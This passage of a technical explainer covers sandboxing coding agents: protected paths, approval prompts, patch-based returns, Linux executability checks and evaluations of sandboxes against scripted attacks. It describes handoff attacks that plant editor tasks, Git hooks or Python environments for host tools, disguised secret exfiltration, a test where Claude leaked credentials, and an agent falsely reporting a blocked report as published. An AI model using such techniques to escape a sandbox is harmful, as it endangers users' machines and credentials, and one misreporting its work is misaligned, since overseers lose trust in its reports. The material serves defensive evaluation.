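A user may have a legitimate reason to want the agent to change a protected file, such as adding a hook that formats code before each commit or repairing an editor task. NVIDIA says that the agent should not make such changes even with approval, and that users should edit these files by hand. Claude Code lets the agent make the change if someone approves it.

Users can't approve writes to protected paths in advance through their settings, because Claude Code checks for those paths before it checks the allow rules. But when the agent tries to edit the project's `.claude` folder, the prompt can include an option to allow all such edits for the rest of the session. NVIDIA advises against saving any approval, because an approval saved for one legitimate change to a file would also allow a malicious one later.

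The most commonly cited figure on approval prompts is Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of them. This rate counts harmful and harmless requests together, so it doesn't show what share of attacks users would miss. Suppose that users see 1,000 prompts, ten of them harmful, and approve 930. The ten harmful prompts could all be among the 70 refused or all among the 930 approved, so users may have missed none of the attacks or every one. To find the rate of missed attacks, an experimenter would have to plant requests known to be harmful and count how many of them users approve.

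Anthropic's other observations are better evidence that approval prompts are weak protection. Besides the decline in attention mentioned earlier, it found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users did. They also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they watched its overall progress instead of checking each step. That may work when an agent is visibly doing the wrong thing, but a one-line change to a settings file is easy to miss and may have no effect until the agent has finished.

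The sandbox's 84% reduction would cut those 1,000 prompts to 160, and people may well read the remaining ones more carefully. But the sandbox avoids prompts by allowing actions inside its boundary, including writing an ordinary build file in the workspace. The agent can therefore prepare a handoff without triggering a prompt.

Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in Claude Code start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a second model decides whether to allow most writes to protected paths. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches roughly 83% of "overeager behaviors" before they happen, so about one in six gets through. The second model normally doesn't receive the files and web pages that the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't influence it directly. It is a useful extra check on a path that the operating system already protects,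 but not a good reason to leave the path writable.

Approval also fails when an attacker fools the user. In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the user's cloud credentials 24 times. The instructions came from the user, so the model had no basis for flagging them as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access would have helped.

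An approval prompt is more useful if it describes what a change will do later, for example that the editor will run a certain program the next time somebody opens the folder. Similarly, Claude Code's auto mode by default blocks a commit or push whose changes would send secrets out of the repository when they run, unless the user approves that specific effect. An organisation can also take some decisions away from the user. OpenAI (2026) sets sandbox requirements that its own staff can't override and logs each approval decision.

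### A separate machine and a controlled return

Unlike protected paths and approval prompts, keeping the agent's whole folder away from the host tools doesn't depend on someone knowing which files are sensitive.

When Claude runs code on claude.ai, it works in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and has no access to the user's own files. The cloud version of Codex also uses containers. It has network access while it installs the project's dependencies, but before the agent starts, it removes any secrets the setup needed and, by default, disconnects from the internet.

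A container usually shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and NVIDIA recommends one for this reason. It says the added overhead is often modest compared with that of the language model. Anthropic ran into other problems with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. At first the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and if that failed to start, users couldn't use Cowork at all. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside. Companies' security software also can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to rely on logs that they retrieve afterwards.

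Even a virtual machine doesn't solve the handoff problem if it shares a live folder with the host. Cowork mounts the folder the user selects, so both machines work with the same files. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, but a change to a build file appears on the user's computer immediately, and an editor there may act on it within seconds. Cowork can also mount a folder read-only, or allow changes but no deletions. Blocking deletions protects the user's work, but only the read-only option stops the agent from changing what host tools read there.

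One solution is to run the host tools inside the sandbox too. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire editor and everything it starts. Editors such as VS Code can run their terminals, tasks and most of their extensions in a development container, where a harmful task can do less damage. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could still send out anything in the container, including the Codex login.

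The other solution is to give the agent a copy of the project and accept only a patch in return. A patch is a text file that lists the lines to add and remove in each file. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a small research agent that works this way. Its model can list, read and search files, run the tests, and finish by returning a patch, but it has no tool for editing files directly. Ark solved eight of ten small maintenance tasks, which shows that the method can work, but not how well it would work on a large project.

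The disposable machine should create the patch that carries the agent's changes back to the host, because running the host's Git on the agent's copy could start programs named in that copy's configuration. An ordinary program can then reject any patch that touches a path outside an agreed list, adds a link, or marks a file as executable. After a person has read the remaining changes, the host can apply them to a clean clone that the agent has never had write access to. Ark repairs some faulty patches before applying them. In such a system, the check and the review have to come after the repair, because otherwise the approved patch may differ from the one applied.

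| What the agent changed | With a writable mount | With a patch to a clean clone |
|---|---|---|
| Git's configuration and hooks | Reaches the host immediately | Stays behind |
| Files that Git ignores, such as a Python environment | Reaches the host immediately | Normally stays behind |
| Editor tasks and agent settings | Reaches the host immediately | The path check can reject it |
| Build files, tests and source code | Reaches the host immediately | Reaches the host after review |
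| Text that another agent may follow | Reaches the host immediately | Reaches the host after review |

A cloud agent can also return its work as a Git branch. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that keeps the user's GitHub login outside the sandbox and checks, for example, that the agent pushes only to the branch it was given. Fetching that branch doesn't copy the agent's hooks or Git configuration. But the push may start a continuous-integration workflow, so the repository's owner should make sure an agent's branch can't change the workflow or reach its credentials.

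Patches make it harder to work alongside the agent. The agent doesn't see edits the developer makes after it receives its copy, and the developer can't try a change until the patch arrives. As with frequent prompts, people may also accept long patches without reading every line.

### Why a no-execute mark is not enough

Linux lets users mark which files the kernel may execute. An administrator can also mount a file system so that the kernel executes nothing on it. Mounting the agent's workspace this way keeps the kernel from executing the files there, but interpreters can still run them.

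Suppose the workspace contains a shell script called `report.sh`. If the user types `./report.sh`, the kernel refuses to execute the file. If the user types `sh report.sh`, the kernel executes the system program `sh`, which opens the script for reading, as a text editor would, and carries out the commands in it. The kernel checks only that `sh` may be executed and that it may read the script. Python, Git and build tools read their files in the same way.

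*Executability check* (2024), part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a flag called `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` that an interpreter can use before running a script. The interpreter opens the file and makes a system call with this flag. The kernel applies the checks it would make before executing the file, including any security policy on the machine, and returns the result without executing anything. The interpreter can then refuse a script that the kernel would have refused. The call indicates to the kernel that a program is about to treat the file as code, which is information an ordinary path rule lacks.

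Two settings on a process, which a sandbox can set and lock, determine what a cooperating interpreter should do with the answer:

| Restrict files | Deny interactive commands | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Runs all scripts and commands; the check only helps administrators see what a stricter policy would block |
| On | Off | Runs a script only if it passes the check, but accepts any command typed by a user or passed as an argument |
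| Off | On | Runs script files without enforcing the check, but refuses typed commands and commands passed as arguments |
| On | On | Runs only scripts that pass the check |

The designers also had to decide which files an interpreter should check. Salaün (2024), in *[RFC PATCH v19 1/5] exec*, wrote that "the line between data and code is blurry", and gave the example of PostScript, a programming language that people mostly use to draw pictures. Salaün proposed that an interpreter should check a file if someone could use its format to leak or change arbitrary files, or to make arbitrary system calls. By this test, an interpreter should check a settings file that names a program to run, but not one that only sets the line length. The test does not cover bugs in the program that parses the file.

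This works only if interpreters make the call. Slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference list Python, Perl, Bash and the standard C library among the software that must change. An older version of the idea worked for more than a decade in CLIP OS, a hardened Linux system, but its developers supplied their own modified interpreters. On an ordinary computer, an editor or build tool that hasn't adopted the check will still run the instructions in the agent's file.

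The check also needs a policy that keeps untrusted files from passing it. If the agent can both write a script and mark it as executable, checking for that mark offers no protection. The Linux kernel documentation therefore recommends that no file be both writable and executable. Huang (2025), in *[PATCH v3 1/2] ipe*, proposed connecting the check to one of Linux's integrity policies, which can restrict execution to files from a verified source. Such a policy would hinder developers, who write and run scripts all day.

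Many hidden interpreters don't use a script file. For example, an editor may take a command from its settings and pass it to a shell as an argument. Restricting files doesn't prevent this, and denying interactive commands would also break many legitimate build tools. The editor would have to check its settings file before using the command.

A script's contents could also change after an `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` call but before the interpreter has read them. The kernel prevents other programs from opening a script for writing when it executes the script directly, but not after this check. *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, a proposal from August 2025, would let interpreters block such changes. For now, the check is most useful on machines where one organisation controls both the interpreters and the files that may run, such as a server with a fixed set of scripts.

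### Build files the agent was asked to edit

Suppose Ana asks an agent to repair a broken build. The agent changes two lines in the `Makefile` and adds a test, and Ana then runs the build to see whether it works. This runs the agent's commands on her machine, which is the purpose of the task. If the `Makefile` were a protected path, the agent could not have made the repair. An approval prompt would only show her a change she had requested, and a patch would contain exactly the files she expected. An executability check that blocked the project's build would be useless to her.

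Roy ran into this limit while trying to keep certain source files secret from an agent that had to compile them. Roy listed 15 ways the contents could reach the agent. The sandbox and the permission rules both covered two of them, the sandbox alone covered seven, and the permission rules alone covered one. Neither covered the remaining five, which included an allowed build whose recipe the agent could edit. Roy tried only two of the 15 and classified the rest mainly from documentation and the known behaviour of shells, so the counts describe one configuration and don't measure how often attacks succeed.

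A rule that permits a build by name also permits whatever commands are in its recipe, so trusting the build is reasonable only if the agent can't edit the recipe or choose the build's options.

Roy considers a broker that would enforce this. The recipe would belong to a separate user account, and the agent could only ask the broker to build a particular version of its code. This suits a project whose build rarely changes, but a person has to do all the work on the build, which rules out Ana's request. The broker also has to limit what it reports, because compiler errors can contain text from the secret files. An agent that learns only whether a build passed can't easily correct its mistakes. Ana has no secret files, so her broker could return the full error messages, but a person would still have to do all the work on the build.

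That leaves Ana to either review the change before running it or run the build in a sandbox. Review works well for two lines in a `Makefile`, particularly if she knows the project. It works less well when those lines call a script that reads a data file the agent also changed. The attack on XZ Utils depended on a chain like this. Review also requires Ana to be careful every time, even the tenth time she reruns a failing test that day.

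A sandbox limits what a build can do even if no one has understood the build. If the sandbox holds no credentials, has no network access and can write only to a disposable copy, even a malicious recipe can do little harm. Some builds don't work under those conditions, for example because they need to download packages, sign the finished program or start other containers. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does watchman, a program that some test tools use to detect changed files.

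When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. If the command runs a build that the agent has just edited, approving the retry lets the agent's changes run with the user's full permissions. Administrators can turn off these retries. It's safer to allow the sandbox to access the one folder or network address that the build needs, or to download the packages in a separate step before the agent starts.

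For everyday work, sandboxing the build is a better default than reviewing the files, because it still helps when a reviewer misses something. Review becomes necessary when the results leave the sandbox. The finished program is built from the agent's files, so running it on the host would create the same risk as running the build there. Ana can test the program in the sandbox during development. Before a release, somebody should review the source code, the build files and the scripts they call, then build that exact version on a clean machine. A separate machine should hold the signing key and sign the finished program without running any of the project's code.

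## Measuring whether a sandbox holds

The sandbox around Ana's build protects her only if it works on her machine, and documentation can't establish that. *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports on a scoring program whose comments said it ran in a sandbox. There was no sandbox, and the program had been running without restrictions.

### What a sound test needs

A test should assume that an attacker already controls the agent, so a script should send the harmful requests directly. Otherwise, the test could count a model's refusal to attempt an attack as a success for the sandbox.

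The tester also has to check what happened. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports on 94 commands that a real sandbox should have blocked. One deleted a decoy file outside the workspace and ended normally, without any message from the sandbox, so only someone who looked for the file would have noticed. The agent's own account is no more reliable. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) describes four runs in which a control blocked an agent from sending a report, and each time the agent said it had published the report.

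Decoy secrets make it easier to check whether a sandbox holds. Commey gave each secret a unique string, then searched the replies and the servers' logs for those strings. Roy's protected files were real, and Roy left 13 of 15 routes untried, partly because a successful attempt would have disclosed the files.

Even a check of real effects can miss leaks. In one experiment, Singh and Srinivasa searched messages for a secret in plain text and some encoded forms. They later found three more leaks by decoding the messages, and could correct the count only because they had kept the messages.

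Testers have to run the same attacks once without defences to check that they can succeed. One of Singh and Srinivasa's attacks was meant to change a protected file, but the agent never changed it, even without restrictions, so the attack's failure in the sandbox was not evidence that the sandbox worked.

A sandbox that blocked everything would pass all these tests, so the tester also needs to run ordinary tasks. In the larger of Singh and Srinivasa's two main experiments, a strict sandbox allowed no harm in 36 attack runs, but only 12 of 24 ordinary runs succeeded. All 12 failures were on tasks that had to send something over the network.

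Finally, the test has to use the same tools as the agent. One of Hickey's probes reported that the sandbox blocked access to stored credentials. The probe read files through the shell, which ran inside the sandbox. The harness's own file-reading tool ran outside it, so the sandbox would not have stopped the agent if it had tried to open the credential files with that tool.

### How Zero-Trust Agent Cells work

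Commey's evaluation of Zero-Trust Agent Cells, published in October 2026, meets most of these requirements. The system's broker, described earlier, checks the actual object behind each name.

In its own sandbox, called a *cell*, the agent can do little more than load the code it needs, read its signing key and connect to the broker. To use files, other programs or the network, it must send the broker a signed request. The broker allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person, and records the decision in a signed log.

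The default policy has 26 rules about paths. The broker applies them to the agent's requests, and also translates them into limits for macOS's built-in sandbox and starts every program inside those limits. Without these limits, an agent that couldn't edit a protected file directly could run a Python script to do it. A program can't wait for approval, so the sandbox blocks anything the broker would hold for a person to approve. Commey compared the broker and the sandbox on 52 cases, and they differed in only three, all of them cases where the design called for a difference.

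### The results on 74 attacks

Commey wrote 74 attacks and ran them against several setups on a Mac. Each attack started in a fresh workspace and ended with a check of its effect, such as whether a decoy secret had reached a server. All 74 succeeded against the setup with no defences.

The weakest of the defended setups had only an allowlist of commands, paths and addresses. The next added a command sandbox modelled on those in commercial agents. The sandbox let programs read the whole computer but write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, and it blocked network access.

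| Kind of attack | Attacks | Succeeded against the allowlist | Succeeded with the command sandbox added | Succeeded against the full system | Held for review by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Handoff to a host tool | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
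| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The full system blocked 58 attacks, but two succeeded by sending a secret to a permitted address in a disguised form. The broker searches outgoing messages for private keys and common kinds of access token, but recognises them only in their usual form.

The totals probably exaggerate the difference between the setups. Eleven of the attacks forge requests or misuse approvals, and the simpler setups have no defence against either. Another ten assume that the attacker controls the agent's own process, whereas a prompt injection usually controls only the tool calls that the model requests. The difference is still large without these 21 attacks. Of the remaining 53, 35 succeed against the command sandbox and still two against the full system.

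Ten of the 74 attacks recreate incidents that other researchers had disclosed. All ten succeeded against the allowlist and six against the command sandbox. The full system blocked seven and held three for review.

### Why every handoff beat the command sandbox

In the eight handoff attacks, the agent left files in the workspace for a host tool to act on later. Four attacks used an editor task, two used a folder that Git accepts as a repository, one used a Python environment, and one used a hook for another agent. The command sandbox allowed all eight because it restricts writing only outside the workspace.

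The test then simulated the developer's actions by running Git in the prepared folder, or starting the planted Python interpreter, outside any sandbox. The agent's program ran with the developer's full rights, and the command sandbox could not restrict it.

This happened in three of the eight attacks. For the other five, which used editor tasks or the hook, Commey checked only that the file the tool would read contained the agent's command, because running those tools requires an interactive editor. Some of these five might have had no immediate effect in a current version of VS Code, which leaves automatic tasks off by default.

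The imitation sandbox also had no protected paths, although real products do. Claude Code's list includes the folder for editor tasks, but Codex's default list doesn't. A list of folder names would not have stopped the attacks that used a Git repository or a Python environment, because tools recognise both by their contents.

The full system held five of the handoffs for a person to review and blocked the three that came from a program the agent had started. But its handoff rules still cover only a list of files used by known tools, so a new tool has no protection until somebody adds a rule for it.

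### Removing defences

Commey also reran the attacks with parts of the full system removed, to find out how much each part contributed. These are some of the results:

| Removed from the full system | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The approval step | 18 |
| Path rules in the sandbox around programs | 7 |
| Finding the actual file before deciding | 5 |
| The whole sandbox around programs | 2 |
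| Special restrictions on Git | 1 |
| The sandbox around programs and the Git restrictions | 5 |
| Refusing links when opening a file | 0 |
| The ban on starting new processes | 0 |
| The refusal of links and the ban on new processes | 1 |

The approval step matters most. Without it, 13 of the 14 attacks held for approval succeeded, along with five that misuse an approval. A reviewer who approved everything would therefore let most of the held attacks through. Nobody answered the held requests in the attack tests, so the result doesn't show how well people would judge them.

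Path rules and the people who answer approval prompts provided all the protection against handoffs. Five of the eight attacks succeeded without the approval step, and the other three succeeded when the sandbox around programs no longer applied the path rules.

Removing that whole sandbox let in fewer attacks than removing only its path rules, because the broker does not run Python at all without a sandbox. This prevents many attacks but also ordinary work, so the number of successful operations fell from 43 to 35 out of 46.

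Removing either the ban on links or the ban on new processes alone had no effect, because the other still stopped the folder swap described earlier. A team that tested one protection at a time and deleted every one that seemed useless would have deleted both.

### Eight flaws that the tests had missed

The existing attacks had not exposed any of the eight flaws that Commey found in the prototype. In one, the rules protected the files in a folder but not the folder's name. Another was a security setting that broke Git's normal comparison of text files. The usefulness test had missed this flaw because it used Git only to get a summary of the changes. Commey fixed all eight and added a test for each.

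A sandbox could therefore score well on the earlier tests despite having eight flaws, and one that scores well on the current tests may have others. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that observation can show that a system is insecure but not that an arbitrary system is secure. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) concludes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. An organisation choosing a sandbox should therefore ask which flaws its makers have found themselves. Eight published flaws with a test for each are a better sign than none, because they show that someone has looked for flaws.

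Commey alone wrote the system, the attacks and the checks, so an outsider would probably think of attacks that Commey did not. The code is public, so others can add them. The evaluation used only one small Python project and scripted requests, without a working agent, and it compared the system with an imitation of commercial sandboxes. The prototype runs only on macOS. The evaluation gives good evidence that a command sandbox alone doesn't stop handoffs, but much weaker evidence of how the full system would perform in a large company.

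### What the protection costs

The full system completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, such as editing a file or running tests, and asked for approval eight times. The simpler setups completed all 46. The full system also completed only four of seven longer workflows. It couldn't create a Python environment, run a build that starts other programs, or commit every changed file with a single command. Staging the files separately solves the last problem, but the build failure would affect many projects because build tools often need to start other programs.

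The delay is much less of a problem. An empty request took 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker writes a record to disk so that nobody can reuse the request. Running Python took 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. Few users would notice this, since a model usually takes much longer to produce its next action. But the broker handles only one request at a time, so a long-running program delays any other agents.

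Scripted operations don't show how an agent reacts when the sandbox blocks an action. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this with 12 agents on 89 programming tasks. Their strictest policy removed administrator rights, made most folders read-only and allowed connections only to 205 listed internet domains and the harness maker's server.

Under this policy, every agent's success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The agent whose success rate fell least had the largest rise in cost. In two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues examined closely, nearly all the extra cost came from agents building replacements for something the policy had blocked.

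Part of the measured loss of usefulness came from the test setup, not the agents' abilities. Seven tasks were impossible under the policy, usually because they required writing to a read-only folder. In five others, the scoring program looked for a tool only in its usual location. On one of these, the success rate rose from zero to 80.6% when the program also looked in the folder where the agents could write. Such errors are worth ruling out before blaming the sandbox or the model.

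### Probes before every run

Davidovich and colleagues also test each sandbox before an agent starts in it. Some probes attempt forbidden operations, both directly and through possible workarounds, such as using a child process. Others check that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the run doesn't count, and a new one starts in a fresh sandbox.

Commey's evaluation tests whether a design can withstand known attacks, while the probes test whether the intended restrictions are currently active on a particular machine. This matters because Claude Code, for example, runs commands without its sandbox by default if the sandbox can't start. The checks of permitted operations also catch a policy that is too strict before it ruins an expensive run.

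The probes are weak evidence of protection against a determined attacker, and Davidovich and colleagues state that they measured how the policy affected performance, not how effective it was as security. The probes also finish before the agent starts, so they can't detect a handoff. A team can add a handoff test on a disposable machine. A script inside the sandbox tries to add a harmless command to each kind of file in the team's inventory, and each command leaves a marker if it runs. After the session, someone opens the folder with the usual editor, Git and build tools, and checks which markers appear.

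### Real products with protections on and off

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, tested six actual products, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. They switched individual protections on and off, used the same AI model throughout, and checked harmful effects separately from completed work. The table shows the average results for products that they could test both ways:

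| Protection | Harmful effects, off | Harmful effects, on | Work completed, off | Work completed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
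| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |

These averages hide large differences between products. Limits on paths reduced harmful effects from 100% to zero in Codex but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. The kind of protection a product has is therefore a poor guide to how well that protection works. The fall in completed work for untrusted projects came entirely from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in them.

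The list of forbidden commands did surprisingly well. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and a real attacker could look for a harmful command that the list leaves out.

### Why these percentages are not probabilities

The full system lost to two of 74 attacks, or 2.7%, but an attack doesn't necessarily have a 2.7% chance of success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a success rate can estimate a probability only for a stated distribution of attacks, meaning how likely each attack is. They discuss attempts to make AI systems comply with harmful requests, but the argument applies to sandboxes too.

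Commey chose the attacks to cover known kinds of flaw, so they aren't a random sample of what attackers do. If the test had included ten more attacks that every defended setup blocks, the command sandbox's rate would have fallen from 76% to 67% without any change to the sandbox. Attackers don't choose at random either, since one who knows that a disguised secret gets through will use that method every time.

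For the same reason, the table of product results can't show which protection is best, because Zhu and colleagues used different tasks and attacks for each product. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of comparison to judging two medical treatments by three-year survival for one and two-year survival for the other. Rates for two sandboxes are comparable only if testers used the same attacks on both and defined success the same way. Even then, a list of the attacks that succeeded is more useful than the rate, since it shows the buyer what to fix or avoid.

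### Questions for a vendor or an internal team

About the sandbox:

- Which processes does it enclose? The answer should cover shell commands, the harness's own file tools, hooks, tool servers and any program the harness starts by itself.
- Is it on by default, and how can a user see which settings are active? Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 protections across 40 products, and 109 of them were off until the user enabled them.
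- If the sandbox can't start, does the agent stop or continue without it?
- Which files can the agent write that Git, an editor, a build tool or another agent will later act on? Who updates that list?
- Do the rules still apply if a program started by the agent writes the file, or if the file has a different name?

About the tests:

- Did the tester assume that an attacker controlled the agent, and did every attack succeed with the defences off?
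- Did the tester check files, servers and running programs, or rely on the sandbox's messages?
- After the agent finished, did anyone open the folder with ordinary host tools?
- Which attacks succeeded, and which ones would succeed if a person approved the request?
- Which ordinary tasks failed, and how much did the sandbox add in prompts, time and cost?
- Which flaws has the team found in its own sandbox, and does each now have a test?
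- Which tests run again when the sandbox, the harness or a host tool changes?
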